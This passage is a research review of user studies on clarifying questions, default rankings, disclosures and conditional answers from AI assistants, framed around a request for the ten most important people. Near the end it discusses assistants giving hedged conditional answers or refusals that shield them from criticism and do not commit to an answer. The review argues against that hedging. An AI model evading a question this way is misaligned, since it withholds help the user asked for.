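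Clicks also varied with the kind of query. People who typed a full question clicked the pane 64% more often than others. Queries with one meaning but several aspects drew about twice as many clicks as ambiguous ones. Zamani and colleagues suggest that users skip the pane for ambiguous queries because these often have one dominant meaning, which the top search results already cover. The running example is closer to a query with several aspects.

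Sometimes a question revealed an ambiguity the user had not noticed. When Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, "Windows 10" got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. The researchers think these users had assumed one version and saw the ambiguity only when Bing asked. A user who takes "important" to mean "influential" without thinking about it might react the same way.

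These comparisons probably cover a minority of users, since Tavakoli and colleagues report low overall engagement with such questions. A click also doesn't show that the question helped.

### Good and poor questions

Zou, Sun and colleagues measured how clarifying questions affect the search itself in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. In their experiment, 89 people completed 241 search sessions on four tasks, such as gathering information before a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no clarifying questions, and the others saw questions that experts and pilot participants had already graded as good, middling or poor. "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" was graded good, "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?" middling, and a question about a New York hospital called Bellevue poor.

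| Questions in the session | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Found it helpful / unhelpful | Correct results saved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% / 50% | 1.9 | 67 s |
| Only poor ones | 3.00 | 22% / 70% | 2.2 | 69 s |
| Only middling ones | 3.63 | 50% / 33% | 1.6 | 56 s |
| Only good ones | 3.65 | 72% / 12% | 3.0 | 90 s |
| One at every search, including good ones | 3.32 | 62% / 28% | 2.5 | 109 s |

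People were most satisfied and found more when they saw only good questions, although they also took longer. When a question appeared with every search, the gain in satisfaction disappeared, even if some of the questions were good. The order also seemed to matter. Satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a poor question came before a good one, and 3.28 when the good question came first.

Most of these differences are uncertain. Satisfaction varied by about a full point between individuals, and search behaviour did not differ significantly between sessions with only good questions and sessions with none. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), which reports another study, reached the same conclusions about good and poor questions but found middling ones harmful, whereas in this study they look about as good as the best.

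The experiment also shows why clicks are a weak measure of a question's quality. People clicked on 26% of the poor questions, 66% of the middling ones and 63% of the good ones. A low click rate may therefore indicate a poor question, but a high rate doesn't show whether the question is middling or good.

*A User Study on Clarifying Comparative Questions* (2022) describes the search experiment closest to the running example. It used questions such as "Which is better, Bali or Phuket?", which lacks a criterion, and "What is the best antibiotic?", which lacks both a criterion and a list of candidates. For both kinds, 70% of participants found clarification useful for getting relevant results. Such questions are fairly common. In *Understanding Comparative Questions and Retrieving Argumentative Answers*, Bondarenko (2023) estimates that about 3% of the questions entered into the Russian search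 engine Yandex in one year were comparative, and that more than 65% of those required opinions or arguments rather than facts.

The 70% measures what people thought of the clarification, and people may like being asked even when it does not help. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), an overview, reports that in a voice search experiment by Johannes Kiesel and colleagues, clarification improved users' experience even where it did not improve the results.

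### An experiment with planted faults

If being asked clarifying questions makes people happier with an answer, it might also make them less careful with it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds, a smart lock, an apartment or a car, planning a trip to New York, or arranging a group dinner. The assistant answered half of the participants immediately, and first asked the other half two questions, each with two possible answers.

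Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an unstated preference. For the smart lock, for instance, one requirement was installation within a week, and the preference was for either fitting the lock oneself or paying someone to do it. The assistant asked about the preferences for two of the three parts. Its answer had a paragraph on each part and followed the participant's choices for those two. For the third, a program picked one of the two options at random.

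Each person saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, an answer might explain how to fit the lock oneself, as requested, but recommend a part that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing the answer with them. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

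In the table, "significant" means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

| | No questions | Two questions | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Accepted the answer unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| – when it was correct | 61% | 76% | Yes |
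| – when it was faulty | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Left the faulty paragraph unmarked | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Usefulness of the answer (out of 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |

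Participants who had answered clarifying questions spent less time on the answer even when it had no fault, so the others' extra time wasn't only spent dealing with problems. But the times in the table start when the answer arrives and leave out the time spent on the questions, so they don't show that asking saved time overall.

People who had answered clarifying questions were more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers. Acceptance of faulty answers rose from 39% to 52%, which is the most worrying result, but acceptance of correct answers rose by about as much, from 61% to 76%. The gap between the two rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so judged by acceptance, people who had answered questions were no worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

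Participants could also reject a faulty answer without seeing the fault, because they disliked one of its suggestions. Requests based on personal preference followed 19% of answers in the group without questions and 11% in the group with questions. Some of the extra acceptance may therefore come from answers that suited people better. All three measures concerning the fault suggest that people were less vigilant after questions, but none of the differences is significant. A larger study could settle whether people miss more faults after questions.

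Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups on any of three survey items. Yet 81% of the participants who were asked questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final answer more. The questions may have increased trust in that answer while the survey items were too general to detect it, or people may be poor judges of what affects their trust. Participants who were asked questions rated them 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

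### Being asked or getting a better fit

The two groups differed in two ways. One was asked clarifying questions and received answers that matched its preferences, while the other was not asked and received answers that matched only by luck. Either difference could make people less critical. Those who have discussed a matter with the assistant may feel that they have settled it together, much as people reach a shared understanding in conversation. Or they may see a suggestion they like and stop reading closely. Zheng and colleagues wanted to study questions as assistants actually use them, and they acknowledge that their design therefore can't separate these explanations.

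A second comparison, within the group that answered questions, shows where the effect occurred. Each person had two faults, one in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about and one in the part it had not asked about. The last column repeats the results for the group that was not asked questions.

| | Fault in a part it asked about | Fault in the other part | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
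| Accepted the answer unchanged | 60% | 43% | 39% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unmarked | 72% | 59% | 57% |
| Named the fault in a request | 23% | 37% | 38% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 37% | 43% | 50% |

The first three differences between the two kinds of fault are significant, and the fourth is not. The same people saw both kinds, so a careless group or a general loss of interest can't explain the gap. Each of the 18 faults appeared equally often in both roles, so the faults in one column were not easier to spot. In the parts the assistant had not asked about, people accepted faulty answers and named faults at almost the same rates as people who had answered no questions. Most of the extra acceptance of faulty answers was in the parts the assistant had asked about.

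This comparison still doesn't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that fits better. The paragraphs about those parts followed the participant's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a random one. Participants who disliked the random option had a reason to examine that paragraph, and might have found the fault that way.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that both explanations are partly true. They think the better fit explains much of where the extra acceptance occurred, while the sense that a matter is settled explains why people felt less need to check the answer as a whole. They also consider familiarity, since participants who had already thought about two of the choices could read about them faster, but this alone would not make them accept more faults.

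Two more groups would help to separate the effect of getting an answer that fits from the effect of being asked. One group would state their preferences in a survey a week earlier, then receive a matching answer without being asked again. The other would answer the assistant's questions but receive a random option. If either group accepted more faults than people who received a random option and no questions, the effect isolated in that group would be responsible.

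After the experiment, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had only suspected a problem had left the faulty paragraph unmarked 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had noticed nothing (92%). Even those who said they had noticed the specific fault had left it unmarked 24% of the time. These recollections are unreliable, since people may claim to have noticed a fault once they know about it. Still, vague doubts seem to rarely lead people to challenge an answer.

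The participants were choosing products and trips for imaginary situations, and they might have read more carefully if they had been spending their own money. The main experiment also tested only one kind of fault, broken requirements. The researchers left out factual errors because only one of the 21 people in a pilot spotted one, while six spotted a broken requirement.

### Before the answer or after it

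*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies of people who brought their own health questions to experimental assistants at Google. The studies show that where a clarifying question appears can determine whether people answer it.

In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of an assistant. One gave an answer immediately and then asked for more details. The other asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight people preferred the version that asked questions first. One participant said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

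The second study used a later version that gave longer answers, with questions in the middle or at the end. Only one person in ten answered them directly. The others moved to a related topic or asked for more detail about something in the answer. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them as rhetorical. Yet participants said they valued the long answers. This is a problem for an assistant that puts a question after a list, because the better the list looks, the less likely the user may be to reach the question or think it matters.

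Sayres and colleagues responded by putting the questions in the main conversation and the best answer so far in a separate column. In the last study, 130 people used the new assistant and an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. The new assistant asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one.

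When people compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one that asked clarifying questions for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its attention to their situation and its understanding of their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which assistant they would use next time. The last result is surprising, since people usually want to return to whatever helped them more. Perhaps they liked the conversation but expected their next question to be simpler.

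The benefit may also depend on the topic. Conversations about the cause of symptoms were longer with the new assistant (5.0 turns against 3.3), while other health conversations did not differ significantly in length (3.4 against 4.4). A patient with a rash has facts the assistant needs and may not know which matter, whereas someone who asks for the ten most important people has few such facts to give. The study changed the layout and the questioning together, so it can't show how much each contributed, and it measured people's opinions of the advice rather than its accuracy.

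*Ask Before or After?* (2026), by Gyuyeon Jung and colleagues, tests timing more directly. According to Zheng and colleagues, it found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort. In Zheng and colleagues' own study, participants found evaluating the answers no more or less demanding after clarifying questions, perhaps because they only had to choose between two options.

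### How many questions people will answer

People will answer many questions when each one brings them visibly closer to what they want. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) had people search for a product using a system that narrowed the options by asking questions about the product. People were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, far more than most assistants would ask. But a shopper has a specific product in mind and can answer by thinking about it. Some of the answers were also wrong, so a system that treats every answer as certain may rule out the right product.

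A user who wants a list of ten names has less reason to be patient. The findings on web search suggest that even two or three questions could spoil the experience if one is poor, particularly if it is the first. No experiment cited here varies the number of questions asked before a ranking, so any limit on questions for such requests is a guess.

Some questions are meant to make the user think rather than to collect information. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) randomly assigned 486 people to work on ideas with one of four assistants, including one that asked questions, or with no assistant. Working reflectively, with the person in the lead, improved the quality of the ideas while preserving their diversity and people's sense of ownership. Zheng and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people became better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason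 about an AI system's answers. They suggest that an assistant could ask such a question after its answer, such as asking the user to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements. The placement problem that Sayres and colleagues found would apply to these questions too.

### Rankings with no planted fault

The experiment with planted faults used a written requirement to determine whether an answer was wrong. The running example has no such requirement, so if a user chooses influence over fame and accepts Michael Hart's top ten unchanged, nobody can count this as a mistake. The difference between 52% and 39% therefore has no direct equivalent for such rankings.

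The fall in requests based on preference, from 19% to 11%, applies more easily to ranking questions. Reasonable lists of important people differ almost entirely because of preferences, so asking users about theirs should lead fewer of them to reject the first list. The size of this effect depends on how many users have a preference to express.

Answering one clarifying question risks seeming to settle more than it does. A user who picks influence has not said how to divide the credit for Christianity between Jesus and Paul, or how to compare a religion with an invention. The user may think that the order follows from their own choice when much of it comes from the assistant's judgments on such points. These judgments are part of measuring influence, so they resemble the requirements that people checked least, which were in the parts the assistant had asked about. The comparison class is more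 like the part that the assistant left out. If the same pattern holds, a user who has answered a question about influence would be about as likely as anyone else to notice that the list is mostly Western. This extrapolates from results on earbuds and door locks, and nobody seems to have tested it on rankings.

The questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment gave a benefit and a drawback for each option, and people still checked less afterwards. So a question that names what each criterion leaves out, such as "Influence, which leaves out most artists, or originality, which leaves out most rulers?", may help users choose a criterion without making them more critical of the list that follows.

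Rankings would, however, make it easier to separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of getting a list that fits better. Some people, such as Newton and Muhammad, rank high by several criteria, so researchers could find criteria that produce the same top ten. They could ask half of the participants to choose between those criteria, give everyone the same list, and then offer a different but equally defensible one. If the participants who had chosen were less willing to consider the second list, the reason could not be that their first list was better, because both groups had received the same names.

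## How do people read a default list, and does stating its criteria help?

When an assistant answers the running example without asking anything, the user gets ten names and has to work out what the order means. No experiment cited here tests how people read a ranking that has no correct order. The closest evidence concerns search results, default options in policies and shops, and AI answers to factual questions, so conclusions about lists of important people are inferences from those cases.

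### Trust in the first result

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more often. They might have trusted Google's order, or the first result might have been better.

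A second phase, with 22 participants, helps distinguish between these explanations. Some participants saw Google's usual order, while others unknowingly saw the top two results swapped. Judges who had not done the searches then compared the results for relevance. The table combines both groups and covers searches in which a participant clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' opinion | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
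|---|---|---|
| First result more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| No difference | 20 | 4 |
| Second result more relevant | 15 | 9 |

When the judges saw no difference between the first two results, participants chose the first five times out of six. Even when the second result was better, most chose the first. These clicks came from very few people, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but relevance alone can't explain the preference for the first result.

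Participants did not rely on the order alone, however. When another group saw Google's results in reverse, the average position of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the original order. They could recognise a bad order because each result came with a short extract. A plain list of names gives readers much less to judge by.

People had good reason to trust Google's ranking, since its first result is usually one of the best. The order of an assistant's list deserves less trust because it can change each time someone asks the same question.

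### Order and opinion

The order of search results can also change what people think. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson report five experiments in which biased rankings shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tried the same method on AI, fracking and whether people are born gay. They recruited 1,137 people in the United States who had no strong views on the topic. Each person read a summary of both sides, chose a side, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but the order differed. One group saw the pages favouring one side first, another saw those favouring the other side first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate. In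 the two biased groups, the number of people on the favoured side rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay.

These figures sound bigger than they are. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people in the biased groups (50%) chose the favoured side before searching, and 155 (63%) did afterwards. That is still a large shift for 15 minutes of reading. Noticing the bias doesn't seem to protect people. Epstein and Li report that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% of participants who noticed it shifted further than the rest.

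A default list only partly resembles these experiments. Someone who stops after the first page of search results has read mostly one side, so the order determines which arguments they see. A user sees all the names in a top ten at once, so their order probably matters less. The names left off are more like the later pages of results. For example, Hart's top ten includes no artists, so a user who receives it sees no case for any.

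An assistant often gives one answer instead of 30 links, which can also influence people. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested this in three experiments with 1,736 people, who got "the answer" to questions about an election from a box above the search results or from a voice assistant. Repetition may add to the influence. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes an earlier experiment in which repeated exposure to similarly biased content, for instance from a simulated Alexa, had additive effects on votes. Newton appears in answers to many questions about great people, so a user could absorb the same standard repeatedly without seeing it stated.

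### Defaults as implied recommendations

Psychologists use "default" for the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, published in 2006, Craig McKenzie and colleagues found that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal what the policymaker favours, and that people take the default as the recommended option. This partly explains why so many people stay with it.

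In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found a large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of a group choosing an option from half to roughly three quarters. Results varied widely, and two studies found the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people saw them as an endorsement or as the status quo, and better for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

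Only some of this applies to an assistant's answer. A pension default takes effect unless the employee fills in a form, whereas a user can ignore a list or ask for another in a few seconds, so we can infer little about rankings from the size of the average effect. Users probably do still read the list as a recommendation, since they asked for the assistant's judgment. A user who asks for the most important people and gets a list ranked by influence may conclude both that these people matter most and that influence is the right measure of importance.

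Stating the criterion would at least keep the user from mistaking it for a different one. But it could also strengthen the second conclusion, because "I ranked these by influence" can sound like advice to care about influence.

### Explanations and sources in AI answers

Recent experiments with AI assistants use questions that have right answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard questions each, with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

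| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Would ask a follow-up (correct / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 71.4% / 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 28.2% / 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 34.4% / 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 12.7% / 25.6% |

People agreed more often with the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both correct and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, although they opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one.

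The last column, the share of people who would ask a follow-up question, matters most for a stated default, because stating the criterion helps only if users who dislike it say so (the probability d in the worked example). With an explanation, that share fell from 71% to 28% for correct answers, and by nearly as much for wrong ones. A sentence naming the criterion is a short explanation, so it may make the answer feel complete even as it tells users what they could object to. The fall probably overstates this risk, since many people who saw an answer without an explanation must have wanted to ask "Why?", which an explanation already answers.

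Kim and colleagues' results also give a reason to state the criterion. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations did not. A stated criterion lets readers notice similar contradictions in a ranking. If an assistant says it has ranked people by their effect on everyday life and then lists a general who won one famous battle, the reader can see that something is wrong. Still, people agreed with about 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, which suggests that many readers would miss such a contradiction.

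Sources are less likely to help with rankings. They let people spot false claims, but a list that uses the wrong criterion may contain none. For example, linking to a good biography of each person in a top ten would make the list look better supported without showing whether it answers the user's question.

Kim and colleagues note that in earlier experiments some ways of communicating uncertainty, but not all, led people to rely on AI answers more appropriately. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" can reduce agreement with wrong answers. In a ranking, they would suggest that the assistant lacks facts, when the question actually lacks a standard for ranking the items.

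Where information appears may matter as much as its content. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. The screen had two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict, instead of links to them. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the system was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the system more and the documents if they trusted it less.

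Taken together with the low rate of clicking in the experiment with Theta, this result suggests that people will use supporting material if it is short and easy to get to. The comparison is loose because the two experiments set different tasks and measured use differently, but it favours stating the criterion in the answer rather than behind a link.

### Warnings and legal disclosures

Some experiments have tested whether telling people about a ranking's slant reduces its influence. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 3,600 participants from 39 countries, using search results about the 2015 British election that favoured either David Cameron or Ed Miliband. One group saw no warning, a second saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured, and a third saw the banner plus a label on each result showing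 which candidate it favoured.

| What participants saw | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | Share of votes after searching, if it began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 39.0% | 70% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 61% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 57% |

The warnings also made people spend more time on lower-ranked results. Disclosure reduced the effect considerably but did not remove it. Only alternating the results for the two candidates removed it completely, which makes sense because an alternating list favours neither candidate.

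A stated criterion resembles the banner because readers can see from it which way the list leans. But the banner was an explicit warning, with a caution symbol and a statement that the ranking was biased. Most users would not take a neutral description like "Ranked by influence" as a warning, so its effect is probably smaller. The results for the labels suggest that detail helps, and a list could also give a reason for each name. But those reasons would be explanations, and explanations made people agree more with Theta. Perhaps the labels worked because readers could see from them what to discount, while Theta's explanations only gave reasons to accept the answer.

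European law requires a weaker form of disclosure. Under a 2019 EU regulation, online marketplaces and similar platforms had to describe in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine their rankings, and why those parameters matter more than others. Search engines had to publish a similar description in plain language. Neither platforms nor search engines had to reveal their algorithms. A directive from the same year covers sites where people search for products from different sellers. These sites have to tell consumers the main parameters and their relative importance, in a section that people can reach directly from the results.

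In effect, the regulation requires disclosure of the criteria and a rough account of their weights, which is more than most assistants give for a top-ten list. But it defines ranking as the prominence of goods and services on a platform or the relevance of results in a search engine, so it does not seem to cover a list of historical figures that a model writes from memory. It is less clear whether it applies when an assistant searches the web or recommends products.

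There seems to be little evidence on whether people read these descriptions. Users rarely clicked on Theta's sources, even though the links were right under the answer and relevant to the question, which is a reason to doubt that they do. A general page about ranking parameters is further away and does not explain why one hotel ranked above another. Such disclosures may still help sellers, regulators and researchers, who have more reason to read them. But a user who wants to know what "important" means in a particular list needs the explanation in the list itself.

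### Research agents that state their assumptions

The closest test of stated defaults involves deep research agents, AI systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Wen and colleagues took complete questions from three test sets and had a language model remove the kinds of information their junior researchers had often left out: scope, exact terminology and preferences. For example, the model removed the mention of surgery from a question about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery, replaced a named species with "a fungus", and cut a request for a detailed comparison of strengths and weaknesses from another question.

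Another version of each question left out every kind of information in the original. Two of the researchers checked the rewritten questions and corrected some. Three agents then answered the complete and incomplete versions, and another model scored each report by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on DeepResearch Bench, one of the test sets.

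| Information removed | DR Tulu | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.391 | 0.431 |
| Preferences | 0.441 | 0.387 | 0.423 |
| Scope | 0.407 | 0.359 | 0.390 |
| Terminology | 0.358 | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| All three | 0.258 | 0.214 | 0.259 |

Missing preferences did the least harm here, and generally did less harm than missing scope or terminology on the other test sets. This scheme counts a ranking's criterion as a preference, but a missing criterion can matter more than these results suggest. The category also includes format and level of detail, and a report on a scientific question has to cover much the same facts whatever the reader prefers. In the running example, by contrast, the criterion determines which names appear.

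The agents' citations were about as reliable when information was missing as when the questions were complete. With all three kinds missing, on average about 51% of DR Tulu's cited documents and 69% of GPT-5.4's supported their claims. The main change was that the reports answered a different or broader question. When the question didn't mention surgery, one agent's report on the bleeding drug focused on bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking citations does not reveal this fault, because a citation can support a claim that is irrelevant to the user's problem.

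Wen and colleagues also found that when only preferences were missing, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 62% to 96% of runs, depending on the agent and test set. They asked the user about the missing preferences in at most about 2% of runs. When all three kinds of information were missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, while the other agents asked in 2% or fewer.

When the agents noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, these runs lost more quality than runs in which the agent noticed nothing. Taken at face value, this means stating an assumption makes answers worse.

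Wen and colleagues suggest a better explanation. An agent is more likely to notice a gap when a question is very unclear, and such questions are harder to answer whether or not the agent states an assumption. Suppose, for example, that an agent loses 0.1 points on each of 80 easy questions and 0.4 on each of 20 hard ones. It states an assumption on 15 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones, and this doesn't change its score on any of them. The runs with stated assumptions still lose (15 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1) / 20 = 0.325 points on average, while the others lose only about 0.12. To measure the effect of stating an assumption, researchers would have to give an agent the same questions twice and tell it to state its assumptions in only one of the two runs.

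The scoring also leaves out the benefit of corrections, since nobody replied to the reports. Corrections help less here than with a list of ten names, because the user has to read a long report before finding the problem and then wait for another report.

Covering several readings at once can lower an answer's score. In one published example, the species name in the question was replaced with "a fungus", and DR Tulu's report covered two kinds of fungal structure and said so openly. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25, partly because much of the report was about something the original question did not ask. In another example, though, the broader answer scored higher than the original.

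### The case for conditional answers

With a conditional answer, the user doesn't have to object to the assistant's choice before seeing an alternative. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that something has to give when a question fits more than one answer. The response cannot be all of the following at once:

- correct in the strong sense that it follows from what the user has said and the known facts
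- free of any preference that those premises do not justify
- decisive, in that it picks an answer

Suppose two answers both fit the premises, and nothing in the premises favours either. A decisive response has to choose one even though it does not follow from the premises, so the choice shows a preference that they do not support. If the assistant adds a criterion, the answer can follow from the premises and the criterion together. But the user did not supply that criterion, so the unsupported preference is now in the choice of criterion.

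Venugopal illustrates this with the question "Which city is better to live in: Bengaluru, Mumbai, or Delhi?" The question does not specify how much weight to give jobs, cost, safety, climate and lifestyle. Venugopal recommends a conditional answer: Bengaluru for a technology career, Mumbai for finance or media, and Delhi for policy or government work.

The argument is sound under its strict definitions, but its conclusion depends heavily on them. Venugopal defines an unbiased response as one that does not present an answer as uniquely preferable "without stating an additional assumption". In the formal argument, however, any choice counts as biased, whether or not the assistant states its assumption. Under the original definition, a default with a stated assumption can be decisive without being biased. It is correct only given that assumption, and Venugopal accepts this weaker kind of correctness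 as a practical way out. The trilemma is therefore a good objection to defaults with unstated assumptions, but it does not show that a conditional answer is better than a default with a stated assumption.

The city example also shows that a conditional answer can contain a hidden default. Venugopal says that a family might care most about safety and a student about cost, yet all the conditions in the recommended answer are about careers. A parent would learn which city suits a technology worker but not which is safest. The answer looks balanced because it names every city, even though its criteria leave out two of the three people it was meant to serve.

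Venugopal advises an assistant to ask a clarifying question if the user has supplied no criterion, give a conditional answer if several criteria are plausible, and recommend with stated assumptions if the user needs a decision. This is not much help with the running example, because a pupil who has to pick ten names by tonight, and has not said how to choose them, meets all three conditions.

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues make a broader case for variety in a 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, the idea that AI systems should serve people with different values. They describe three ways a model could do this. It could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when a user asks, or give different answers in the same proportions as some population would. They call the first "Overton" pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable.

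For rankings, Overton pluralism amounts to a conditional answer, and users can correct a stated default because the assistant can adopt a different perspective. The third approach, answering in proportion to how many people hold each view, suits opinion surveys better than individual users. Suppose that 60% of people mean influence by "important" and 40% mean originality. An assistant that chooses between the two in those proportions gives a user the right list with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always chooses influence, the probability is 0.6. The user also can't tell which kind of list they have unless the assistant says so. One advantage of proportional answers is that the 40% sometimes get the list they want without asking.

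### Burden and evasion

Conditional answers take longer to read, since three lists of ten could contain 30 names when the user asked for ten. But the lists usually overlap. If six names appear on all three, there are at most 18 different names, and an assistant could give the six once. The user would also learn that those six people stay on the list under all three criteria, which no single list could show.

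It is less clear that extra options put people off. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on "choice overload", the idea that too many options make it harder to choose. The effect averaged close to zero, although it varied widely between experiments. In most of them, people chose among things such as jams or chocolates. Choosing among criteria may be harder, because people have to think about what they value as well as what they like.

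The more serious objection is that a conditional answer evades the question. Someone who asks a well-read friend for the ten most important people wants the friend to commit to an answer. "It depends what you mean by important" is true, but the asker may already know that and want help deciding. Conditions can also protect the assistant from criticism without informing anyone, since an assistant that never says who matters most can hardly be wrong.

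Venugopal replies that a conditional answer or a refusal can be the only way to stay correct. That is fair when the assistant has no basis for choosing, as in Venugopal's example of a scholarship committee that has not said whether merit or need comes first. But in the running example, the assistant usually has some basis. Influence is a common reading, and the assistant can say so. Treating every reading as equally likely would be a mistake, much like the one Venugopal points out in responses that call two options equally good without support.

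An assistant that gives a separate list for each criterion also has to put one of them first. If readers treat that list as they treat the first search result, many will assume it is the recommended one and pay less attention to the rest. The answer would then work partly as a default list with a stated criterion, followed by alternatives. No experiment cited here tests this, but it would explain why some users might find such answers less evasive than the objection suggests.

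How useful the alternatives are depends on the task. A quiz-setter who needs ten names for an answer sheet has to discard most of an answer that covers several criteria. A pupil writing an essay on what makes a person important may find the names that change with the criterion more useful than the ones that stay the same.
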